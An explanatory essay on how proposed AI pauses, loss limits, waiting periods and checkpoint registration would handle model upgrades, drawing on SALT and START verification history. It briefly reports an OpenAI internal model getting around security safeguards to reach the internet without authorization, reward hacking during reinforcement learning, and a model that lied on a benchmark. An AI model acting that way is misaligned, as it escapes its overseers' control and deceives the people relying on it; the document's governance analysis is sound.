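On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations, which had confirmed that the release was safe.

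Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model, which would mean the public used a frontier model for seven days before Google announced it. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. A developer can also raise scores by improving how a model uses extra inference compute, as OpenAI's charts for o1 showed.

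Google's first answer was inadequate even if it was accurate, because the framework's test, as Gallagher quotes it, is whether performance has materially increased, not whether the weights have changed. A score more than twice as high is strong evidence of a material increase, although part of the gap may have existed before the update, since the comparison is with Gemini 3 Pro and not with the earlier version of Deep Think. Google's second answer is better, because additional evaluations may have been all that its framework required. But the company had not published them, so customers had to trust its account of the results.

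### What version names reveal

A higher version number is weak evidence that a model is more capable, at least within a single area of risk. OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks allow a direct comparison of four models released within a few months of each other. OpenAI counted an attack as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Completed, out of all 15 attacks | Completed, out of the 11 that all four models tried |
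|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 7, with 4 not tried | 7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 | 10 |

On this test, GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8 attacks, compared with 9 for the 5.1 Codex model. That difference is too small to show that GPT-5.2-Codex was worse, and OpenAI considered it stronger than earlier models overall. The 5.3 Codex model completed four more attacks than GPT-5.2-Codex and received a new risk rating. Adding a word to a model's name can also come with a larger improvement than raising its version number. GPT-5-Codex completed two of the four attacks in the November card that GPT-5 had failed, while the later GPT-5.1 completed only one.

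A model's name is an even worse guide to how a developer made it. OpenAI gave GPT-4o, o1 and o3 different names although their base models had about the same pretraining loss, and Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under one name. A developer can also use a name that describes a model's purpose as an excuse for not applying its own rules. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. Gallagher reports that xAI considered the rule inapplicable because the model was for coding.

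A regulator would learn more if developers kept a short record of which checkpoint each model started from, how much training they added, and which earlier test results they relied on. OpenAI gave some of this information for GPT-5-Codex, describing it as a version of GPT-5 with further reinforcement learning. It also described the strengths of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of the series to get a High rating in cybersecurity, but did not say whether they came from a new base model or from more training of an old one.

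## How would a pause or waiting period treat upgrades?

Calling an upgrade significant usually means more tests and another report under a developer's safety policy, but under a pause or waiting period it means delaying a valuable upgrade for weeks, months or longer. A company would therefore gain much more by calling a change minor, which makes the wording of the rule more important.

Four proposals published since November 2025 draw the line in different places.

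| Proposal | What triggers it | What it blocks | What companies could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP, or post-training an older model above 10^23 | The training itself | Use existing models, add tools, do small training runs |
| Limit on pretraining loss | A base model that predicts text better than an agreed level | Training past that level until monitoring improves | All post-training, tools, scaffolding and inference compute |
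| Waiting period | A model with "significantly greater capabilities" | Using it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days | Train it further, use it for other work, do research with older models |
| Checkpoint registration | Any checkpoint in a model family that is substantially more capable | Internal use of each checkpoint, except safety testing, for 10 to 90 days | Keep training the same weights, use checkpoints that have finished their wait |

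### A treaty that limits changes to old models

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

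The 10^24 FLOP limit alone would leave a gap, because models above it already exist. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both have published weights, so anyone with enough chips could train them further in repeated rounds, each just under the limit. The draft narrows this gap by also barring post-training above 10^23 FLOP on older models.

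The treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP is very small for a large model. The hypothetical developer's approved model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the limit is 0.02% of its original compute, and the 1% fine-tuning would use fifty times the limit. Under the EU's one-third test, another company could add about 1,700 times the treaty's limit before the result counted as a new model. Like any such limit, the treaty's would have to apply to the total of all rounds.

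Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, including those far above the limits. The treaty is meant to stop AI from becoming more capable, and they consider current applications safe enough to keep. A ban on use would be much harder on the public and do little more to stop AI from advancing.

Limiting changes is also more practical once a developer has published a model's weights. Nobody can recall the copies, and people can run them on a handful of chips, but improving them substantially usually takes more chips. The draft would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s working at half speed perform roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOP a day. They could easily run many published models, but would need about five months to reach the limit on post-training and four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

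Upgrades that use little compute could still add a great deal of capability. Teaching WebGPT to use a browser took about 0.01% of the compute used for its original training. The same share for the hypothetical model would be 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The post-training limit would not prohibit such a run, though the coalition could refuse to approve it. New tools, scaffolding and extra inference compute can also improve a model without any training.

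Scher and colleagues answer part of this objection by proposing restrictions on research, because they expect better algorithms and software to keep raising capabilities even without large training runs. The restrictions would cover certain machine learning research and could perhaps stop a company from developing much better scaffolding. They would do less to stop a customer from connecting an old model to existing tools.

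The limits are also far below those in current law. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 FLOP. But those laws mostly require reports, while the treaty is meant to stop dangerous models from existing. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting a limit too high would do massive harm. Algorithms also improve each year, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP may produce a much stronger model by the time a treaty takes effect than it would today.

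In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects any halt to AI development. He thinks a halt is infeasible and would give up great benefits, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes companies can build it safely if they slow down.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They agree that an American pause alone would achieve little, since they estimate a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, but they see this as a reason to negotiate with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) would have the United States pause AI research and development first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume slowly only if talks failed.

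### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. He prefers loss to ordinary benchmarks because benchmarks become uninformative as models improve. He also links loss to particular abilities. GPT-4's loss was around 0.91, and OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge once its models' losses fell below 0.8.

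The proposal is an outline. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that it does not specify a threshold, a safety milestone or who would verify compliance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the proposal, but his praise does not make it company policy.

A loss limit can catch a change that a compute limit misses. The hypothetical developer's new pretraining run uses the same amount of compute as the approved model did, but its better algorithms should give it a lower loss. Continued pretraining could also cross the loss limit. The other six changes could not, because they don't change the base model.

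**Companies could manipulate a model's measured loss.** Loss is the average of −ln p over all the pieces of text in a test, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If the model gave even one of those pieces a probability of zero, its loss is infinite. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show that a company could use this to cheat, because a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinite measured loss.

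Auditors would notice an infinite loss, but a company could inflate the loss more subtly. If one piece of text in a thousand contains some rare symbol, the company could train its model to give that symbol a probability of 10^−50. Each occurrence would add about 115 to the total loss, which would raise the average by 0.115. A model with a true loss of 0.79 would then have a measured loss of about 0.90, close to GPT-4's, but would be no worse at anything else.

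Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps give the model a short round of training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They worry more about cases where nobody can tell whether a company is cheating. For example, a company might change how it divides text into pieces, or train the model to predict several pieces at once. Either change could have a legitimate purpose and also make the loss look worse.

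According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, raises a similar concern that a company's training setup and the format of the test can both change the measured loss. He still calls loss an excellent research tool. A company has no reason to distort loss when using it to guide its own work, but it does when it has to keep loss above a limit.

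**The limit could push companies toward reinforcement learning.** Loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, so a company at the limit could keep improving its models that way. Faisal reports Kaplan's concern that companies might build smaller base models and do more post-training on them, which could be less safe. A cap on loss alone would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

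The safety concern has some basis. During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to get the reward in ways its developers did not intend. Scher and colleagues note that models trained to reason are especially prone to this.

Larsen and colleagues accept much of this and go further. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build still smarter systems despite the cap. But they see this as a reason to add limits on post-training later, and they think even an incomplete standard would be better than none because it would give companies something concrete to amend.

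A limit on loss alone would exempt the kind of upgrade that took OpenAI from GPT-4o to o3. Pachocki acknowledged this gap himself, and his phrase "other measurements" allows for measures that would cover it. Kaplan suggests a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would at least reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. With those additions, the two companies' positions are fairly close.

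Neither version would stop companies from discovering better training methods and saving them for later, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If the limit ended, or if a company broke it, a company could use all its saved discoveries at once and quickly return close to its original path. Thieves could also pass the discoveries to a company outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms too. They add that a delay can be worthwhile even if progress is faster afterward, because it gives people more time.

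### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's proposal is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Companies already use AI for parts of this work. He wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

Under his proposal, a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The company could keep training the model, use it for other purposes and continue its research with older models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version for each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

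Both phrases could let some upgrades avoid a wait. "Significantly greater" needs a baseline, and if the baseline moves with each upgrade, a series of small gains might never trigger a wait. "Advances the frontier" could refer to the company's own best model or the best model anywhere. On the second reading, a company slightly behind its rivals could improve its models for months without waiting.

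More careful wording could solve some of this. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a LessWrong forum post by elifland and romeo (2026), describes two ways to write such a rule. Under an age test, a company may do AI research only with models that are at least, say, three months old. Under a capability test, it may use any model that is no more capable than the best one it had three months ago. An old model with a large new round of reinforcement learning might pass a carelessly written age test, but it would fail the capability test if the training had made it much better. A model with a new safety patch would pass the capability test right away.

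The same post slightly favors capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving AI instead. This largely avoids having to decide which upgrades count, because a training run counts toward the cap whether it starts from scratch or from an old checkpoint. The post describes having both policies as ideal, since the cap would slow progress immediately and the wait would have more lasting effects.

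Another possible amendment would require public release during the wait. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a company to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough for public use, it has even less reason to trust the model with building the next one. Releasing it would also let outsiders find problems and see how far AI had advanced.

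Patel's version again raises the question of when two models count as the same, because the public model can differ from the one the company uses. He would let Anthropic do research with Claude Mythos as long as the public had access to its counterpart, Claude Fable. He would also let the public model refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. These exceptions are sensible, but the public would then be testing a model that lacked the ability the rule was mainly meant to address. A company might also argue that a heavily upgraded internal model was still the counterpart of the one it had released.

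The main objection to Amodei's proposal is that 60 to 90 days is too short. Lifland supports the wait as a first step and sees value in Anthropic practicing it, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The proposal addresses this objection by letting an agency extend the wait as the risks become clearer. For that to happen, Congress would have to create the agency, and the agency would have to be willing to use its power.

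### Registering every checkpoint

The nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggested for models used in AI research left open whether every round of fine-tuning should restart it.

Anna Wang would solve this by giving each checkpoint its own waiting period. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, LessWrong, 2026), Wang proposes that a developer file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the weights, and it changes if even one weight changes. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those involving many copies working together or tasks that last for weeks.

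Continuing to train a checkpoint's weights does not count as using it, so training never has to stop. If a developer files a new checkpoint every week and the wait is 10 days, its staff will always have a checkpoint filed between 10 and 17 days ago that they can use. A last-minute round of reinforcement learning produces a new hash and starts a new wait, but staff can still use the older checkpoint.

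Wang considered also blocking training of the next checkpoint but decided against it, because it would have given developers a reason to take fewer checkpoints for testing, and they would have built up better algorithms while they waited.

**Coverage extends to the whole family.** The rule applies to a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints, at any stage of training, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. This works well against a series of small upgrades, because each is compared with that last model rather than with the upgrade before it. Once the upgrades add up to a substantial gain, every checkpoint in the family has to wait from then on, however small the change. A minimum capability level exempts harmless models.

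One drawback is that a safety patch has to wait as long as a major upgrade. Wang includes an emergency exception that lets the auditor release a single named checkpoint to respond to a specific incident, such as a model that is already causing damage. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision. Ordinary repairs would still have to wait, which seems tolerable at 10 days but harder to justify at 90.

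The larger weakness is that a hash identifies only the weights. After a checkpoint completes its wait, the developer could connect it to new tools, or to scaffolding that runs a hundred copies of it, without changing the hash. The safety tests would have covered a less capable system. The developer could file a description of them along with the hash, but someone would have to decide how much the tools and scaffolding could change before a new wait began.

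The rule also depends on what counts as a new model family. A developer that trained a smaller model on a covered model's answers might call the result a new family. The developer would then have to wait only if the smaller model was itself substantially more capable than the baseline. Wang would penalize a developer that wrongly told the auditor its model was not covered, but does not specify the size of the penalty.

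### How much time would a wait gain?

Two analyses use a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, to estimate the effect of a wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence. Lifland estimates the delay to two earlier milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

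| Length of wait | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 for the first two milestones | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The two sets of results agree, but they are not independent evidence because they come from the same model.

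A 60-day wait can cause a delay of 126 days because the wait applies to every generation of models. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a company needs 120 days of research to build each new model, and that each model doubles the speed of research once staff can use it.

| | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model finished | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Second model finished | Day 180 | Day 187 | Day 210 |
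| Third model finished | Day 210 | Day 224 | Day 270 |
| Fourth model finished | Day 225 | Day 246 | Day 300 |

With a 60-day wait, staff spend days 120 to 180 working without the first model's help and complete half the research for the second. The first model then becomes available, and they finish the other half in 30 days instead of 60. They lose 30 days on the second model, another 30 on the third and 15 on the fourth, 75 in total.

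Gould and Bostock say the delay they found isn't much longer because the staff keep doing research with the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

The short wait also causes more delay per day of waiting than the long one. In the example, 14 days of waiting cause 21 days of delay, or 1.5 per day, while 60 days cause 75, or 1.25 per day. The long wait causes less delay per day because staff finish the fourth model before the wait on the third has ended. Gould and Bostock's results have the same pattern, with about 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting for the short wait and 2.1 for the long one.

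Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time. Lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days added about 1.9 days of delay for each extra day. If that rate held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. The agency Amodei has in mind could impose a wait that long, but it would be at least twice as long as the one he suggests starting with.

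**The estimates assume a strict rule.** Lifland assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, and called this generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities.

To see how much the assumption matters, suppose "significantly greater" means more than 5 points on a capability index above the last model to complete a wait, and a company's best model improves by 14 points a year. The company could use every upgrade immediately for about 130 days, until the total gain passed 5 points. It would then have to wait 60 days before using its next upgrade. When the wait ended, the newly eligible model would become the baseline, and the company could gain another 5 points above it without waiting. The wait would hold back its research for only about 60 days in every 130.

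If progress were twice as fast, the company would gain 5 points in 65 days, and the wait would apply for 60 of them. The exemption for small upgrades would therefore matter less as progress sped up. It would matter most in the early months, when a wait has the longest time to compound. Wang's rule is closer to what Lifland modeled, because under it every checkpoint has to wait once a family is covered.

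**The dates depend heavily on other assumptions.** Lifland describes his figures as medians of wide distributions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) alters the same model so that AI is slower to learn how to judge whether a promising result has real value or only scores well on what researchers can measure. This skill is hard to train because people can check it only through real-world use. With the change, the model predicts that nearly all white-collar work will be automated in February 2029. If AI learns the skill as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date moves to June 2027. This 20-month difference is four to six times the delay Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait.

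The estimates are still useful, but they are more reliable for comparing policies within one model than for predicting dates. In both analyses, a longer wait gains more time. If AI research speeds up more slowly than assumed, a wait would have a different effect from the one in the table, and neither analysis includes an estimate of the difference.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. Faisal puts the delay at six weeks. Lotz reported that Amodei said it was a precaution, not a response to an incident. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

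Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Still, the six-week delay gains far less time in this model than a two-week wait that applies to every new system.

A company recovers most of the time lost to a delay because its research continues in the meantime. A run that starts six weeks late can use six more weeks of discoveries, so it should produce a better model than the original run. The main loss is the help that the earlier model would have given the company's researchers during those weeks. A waiting period repeats that loss with every generation, unlike Anthropic's one-time delay.

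The delay may be worth more than two or three days of safety, because Anthropic could use the six weeks to fix security problems before it has a stronger model to protect. A forecast of when capabilities arrive wouldn't include that benefit.

But Anthropic can still upgrade its existing models while pretraining is delayed. Its researchers can give them more reinforcement learning, better tools and more inference compute throughout the six weeks, then use the improved models to prepare the January run. If the 14-day wait covers only models that advance the frontier, Anthropic will have to decide which of those upgrades do so.

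## Could anyone check whether an upgrade has crossed the line?

If a law required a waiting period like Anthropic's, someone outside the company would have to check which of its models had to wait. How well they could check would depend on what the law had them measure. Missile negotiators faced the same problem, and by 2010 they had settled on a definition of a new missile that an inspector could check with a measuring tape.

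### Why throw-weight was harder to check than size

In the 1970s neither the United States nor the Soviet Union let the other's inspectors into its missile bases. Each relied on its own satellites, radars and listening stations. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), SALT I limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly because of what the two countries could monitor.

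The United States could measure Soviet silos fairly well, but the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that American officials had not expected the SS-19 missile to fit in a slightly enlarged older silo.

SALT II limited the missile itself. Satellite photographs could show a test missile's length and diameter, but analysts had to calculate its launch-weight and throw-weight, largely from telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a flight test. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that telemetry also indicates how long the engines burned and how often the missile maneuvered to release reentry vehicles.

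A test used about 50 channels of telemetry, according to an American official in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press article about the SALT II talks. The official worried about losing the data on fuel flow in particular, because without it the missile's range, launch-weight and throw-weight would be hard to determine. A simplified calculation shows why:

1. Analysts use the fuel flow to estimate the thrust of the last engine, say 100,000 newtons.
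2. Just before the engine stops, it accelerates the missile at 50 meters per second squared. Dividing thrust by acceleration gives a mass of 2,000 kilograms.
3. The empty last stage weighs 900 kilograms, which leaves a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms.

Suppose the analysts had to guess the thrust, and it was really 110,000 newtons. The mass would then be 2,200 kilograms and the throw-weight 1,300 kilograms, or 18% more than they thought. SALT II limited changes in throw-weight to 5%.

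Telemetry could also reveal things that photographs couldn't. The Soviet SS-20 was officially an intermediate-range missile, and the Soviet Union encrypted its test data. According to the Heritage Foundation, American analysts decoded some of the data and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. Replacing the ballast with fuel would have given the missile intercontinental range.

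### SALT II's rule on encryption

The Soviet Union had argued in the SALT II talks that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. In December 1978, US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance tried to get Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko to accept that encrypting telemetry could be a violation. Vance reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) that Gromyko accepted a ban on denying telemetry where this impeded verification, but had not expressly acknowledged that denying telemetry would ever impede it.

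The next day Vance told Gromyko that the Soviet practice of July 29 would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (Vance, 1978) cites as evidence of agreement that Gromyko "did not contradict" this. After the Soviet Union encoded data from another test that December, the United States warned that it would consider this a violation under the new treaty. The Soviet Union had not responded when the news article *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* appeared.

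SALT II allowed each country to encrypt telemetry from its missile tests, except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". It did not list the data that verification required, so the country conducting a test decided what it could encrypt. According to *SALT Shakers* (Miller, 1985), the wording was vague because both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and because a more specific rule would have required the United States to disclose what its intelligence services could collect.

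According to Miller, the Soviet Union encrypted significantly more of its test data after 1981. The Reagan administration (1985) reaffirmed its finding that this violated SALT II. The Soviet Union replied that it was following the treaty and asked for more specific charges. The Federation of American Scientists was skeptical of the administration's charges but thought the Soviet Union was obviously trying to exploit loopholes and ambiguities.

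The rule was badly designed because it depended on how much the missing data hampered the other country's analysts, which only that country knew. A specific answer to the Soviet question might have revealed which data the Americans could do without. The missing data seems to have mattered, since the SS-25 dispute depended on throw-weight.

### START I made each country share its data

START I largely banned encryption and jamming during flight tests. It also required each country to give the other recordings of its telemetry, which are of little use to someone who doesn't know how the data is arranged. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* describes what the testing country had to hand over within 50 days:

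- tapes of all the telemetry it had broadcast, with a summary of how it had recorded each one;
- a description of the data format, including how to find and decode each measurement;
- the factors for converting the data on acceleration and on the separation of stages and reentry vehicles into physical values;
- a calculated acceleration profile for every stage and for the bus that releases the reentry vehicles, to help the other country work out the throw-weight.

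Neither country had to take any particular measurement during a flight. But if a country lacked the measurements to calculate the acceleration, it had to supply an acceleration profile based on its engineers' estimates. If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the recipient had 45 days to complain, and the other country then had 30 days to explain or send a new copy. Each country also had to let the other acquire the equipment to play the tapes.

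START I added 12 types of on-site inspection. Inspectors could check a missile's declared characteristics at special exhibitions and examine deployed missiles to see whether they carried too many reentry vehicles. The inspections mainly confirmed information that the countries had already exchanged or collected with their satellites. Together with the telemetry, the inspections allowed the treaty to use throw-weight in its definition of a new missile.

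US Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify New START, which no longer limited throw-weight. Russia had resisted sharing the data, calling this unfair because it was testing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. The two countries agreed to exchange data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year, mainly to build confidence.

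New START's definition was much easier to check, but a missile could become far more dangerous without counting as new, because better guidance or a new fuze need not change any of the features the definition covered. This gap was tolerable because the treaty separately capped total warheads and missiles. An AI rule that relies on its definition alone would have no such caps to limit the danger.

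Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects a similar trade-off in deciding when a treaty should relax its limits on AI. Conditions that accurately capture the risk are generally harder to verify. Finke would still give accuracy more weight than verifiability, whereas New START's negotiators did the opposite when they defined a new missile.

### What each AI upgrade would leave behind

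The hypothetical developer's eight changes would leave very different evidence. The table assumes that the developer trains on 100,000 H100 chips working at half speed, which together perform about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

| Change | New fingerprint of the weights? | Training time | What users might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety patch | Yes | Negligible | More refusals |
| Browser and code tools | No | None | A new feature |
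| Scaffolding for 100 copies | No | None | Better results on long tasks |
| 100 times more inference compute | No | None | Slower answers or higher prices |
| Fine-tuning with 1% | Yes | About 1 day | Different answers in some fields |
| Reinforcement learning with 30% | Yes | About 5 weeks | Better results, especially in coding and mathematics |
| Continued pretraining with 50% | Yes | About 8 weeks | Broad improvement |
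| New pretraining run | Yes | Almost 4 months | Broad improvement, usually with a new name |

**Fingerprints**, or hashes, are the most precise of these methods. Software companies have long used them to let customers check that they downloaded the right file. The proposal to register every checkpoint would put them to a new use.

START I similarly used serial numbers on mobile missiles, which inspectors could compare with a shared database. New START extended the system to all the missiles and heavy bombers it covered. Critics objected that the United States could not confirm that each number was unique, because Russia supplied the list. A hash is better in this respect because an auditor can recalculate it from the weights.

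The auditor still needs access to the weights the company is actually running. Customers can't calculate the hash of a model that stays on the developer's servers. A hash also doesn't indicate how much a model has changed. A safety patch, five weeks of reinforcement learning, and compression to make the model cheaper to run all produce a completely different hash.

**Computing records** give a better idea of how large a change is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of advanced chips and reviews of computing logs, which it compares to tax audits. It also suggests building FLOP limits into the chips, but acknowledges that some of its proposals, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready to use.

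Such records would work best for the last three changes in the table, which use a very large number of chips for weeks or months. Small training runs are much harder to find. An upgrade like WebGPT's, scaled up to the hypothetical model, would take the same chips about 17 minutes.

Reinforcement learning is also difficult to audit because much of its computing power goes into having the model attempt tasks, which is the same sort of work as answering customers' questions. An auditor would need to know what each job was for as well as how busy the chips were.

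Records also measure only what went into a model, so they would miss the gains from better algorithms in the new pretraining run. To account for this, Al Ramiah and colleagues would revise the compute threshold whenever a broad set of capability tests showed that a model had reached a given level of performance with less compute than before.

**Tests through the public interface** require no cooperation from the developer. A tester saves a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, asks the same questions later and checks whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. The tester has to ask each question repeatedly because a model can answer it differently each time. If one version answers "yes" 50% of the time and another 60%, the tester needs nearly 400 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using many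 questions together reduces the number of answers needed per question.

Researchers at Stanford University demonstrated such a test in 2024. Using an average of about 10 answers per question, it had a median detection rate of 77% across the kinds of alteration they tried. They also applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those produced by the weights Meta had published.

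The Stanford researchers could compare each service with published weights. For a closed model, the tester would need answers saved at the time of approval or a copy of the old version. The tester would also not know what caused a difference, since new weights, new instructions and a different randomness setting can all change a model's answers.

These tests don't work on a model that a company uses only internally. They would therefore do little to enforce a waiting period, which mainly limits how soon a company's own researchers can use a new model.

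**Placing evaluators inside a company** could cover more of the changes than any other method. Arms control has a precedent in START I, which let American monitors permanently watch the missiles leaving the Soviet plant at Votkinsk. They could count the mobile missiles the Soviet Union was making, where satellites had allowed only an estimate. The United States ended the monitoring in December 2009, as the treaty was about to expire.

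An evaluator with similar standing access to an AI company could compare hashes, read computing logs, test unreleased models and ask engineers what they had changed. Outside testers have demonstrated less so far. In 10 hours with GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK AI Security Institute showed that outsiders can find important faults quickly, but it did not show that they could keep track of every upgrade.

Six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, which may be a step toward checking upgrades. Whether the auditors can do this will depend on how much access they get, including to unreleased models.

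### Scaffolding, prompts and inference compute

An outsider would have the most trouble detecting upgrades that involve no training. Instructions and scaffolding are text and code that an engineer can change in minutes. After such a change, the weights still have the same hash, and the computing records show no training run. A new browser tool is easier to spot if the company offers it to the public, but not if only its own staff use it.

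More inference compute uses more chips, but the increase can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in demand. Suppose a company's model performs 10,000 similar tasks a day and the company gives one of them 100 times as much computing power. Total use rises by about 1%. If that one task is research on the next model, it could matter much more than the other 9,999.

There is better evidence inside the company. Software teams normally keep a history of changes to their code, and a model's servers can record how much computing power each task used. An evaluator could read both. A regulator could also require a hash of the instructions and scaffolding, but engineers change these so often that a changed hash alone would be almost useless as a sign of a major upgrade.

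None of this would cover a customer who builds scaffolding on their own computers. The developer can see the requests that reach its model, but not necessarily the program that combines the answers. If the customer runs published weights, the developer sees neither the requests nor the program.

### Measured capability depends on the testers' effort

A capability test can in principle detect any upgrade, because it measures what the whole system can do. But the result also depends on how hard the testers work to draw out the model's abilities.

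The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to how many tasks a model completes. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. On 15 such tasks, the same model would complete an average of 1.5 with one attempt at each and about 12 with 16 attempts at each.

The software testers use also matters, and may explain why GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse in Irregular's tests than in OpenAI's. A successful test proves that a model can do something, but a model may fail only because the testers did not find the right method.

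This makes it hard to separate a better model from better testing. Suppose an approved model scores 140 on a capability index in January. In July its upgraded version scores 148, but the testers have also improved their scaffolding. If they retest the old model with the new scaffolding and it scores 145, the upgrade to the weights accounts for only 3 of the 8 points gained. A rule that permits a gain of 5 points would not count the upgrade as a new model if the rule excludes scaffolding, but it would if the rule covers the whole system, because then all 8 points count.

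A regulator should therefore keep the approved weights and test the old and upgraded versions with the same tools, number of attempts and inference compute. It would need to revise the test conditions often, because newer scaffolding may let an old model do more than anyone could get it to do when it was approved.

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, because testers can't check for dangers they haven't thought of. Compute is also easier to measure objectively before a model exists. This argument is strong for limiting new training runs but weaker for limiting upgrades, because many upgrades use little or no training compute.

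### How quickly would a check have to work?

During the SALT talks, the United States considered a treaty adequately verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same idea to two rival countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI development. Either can secretly resume, and the other needs enough time to find out and react.

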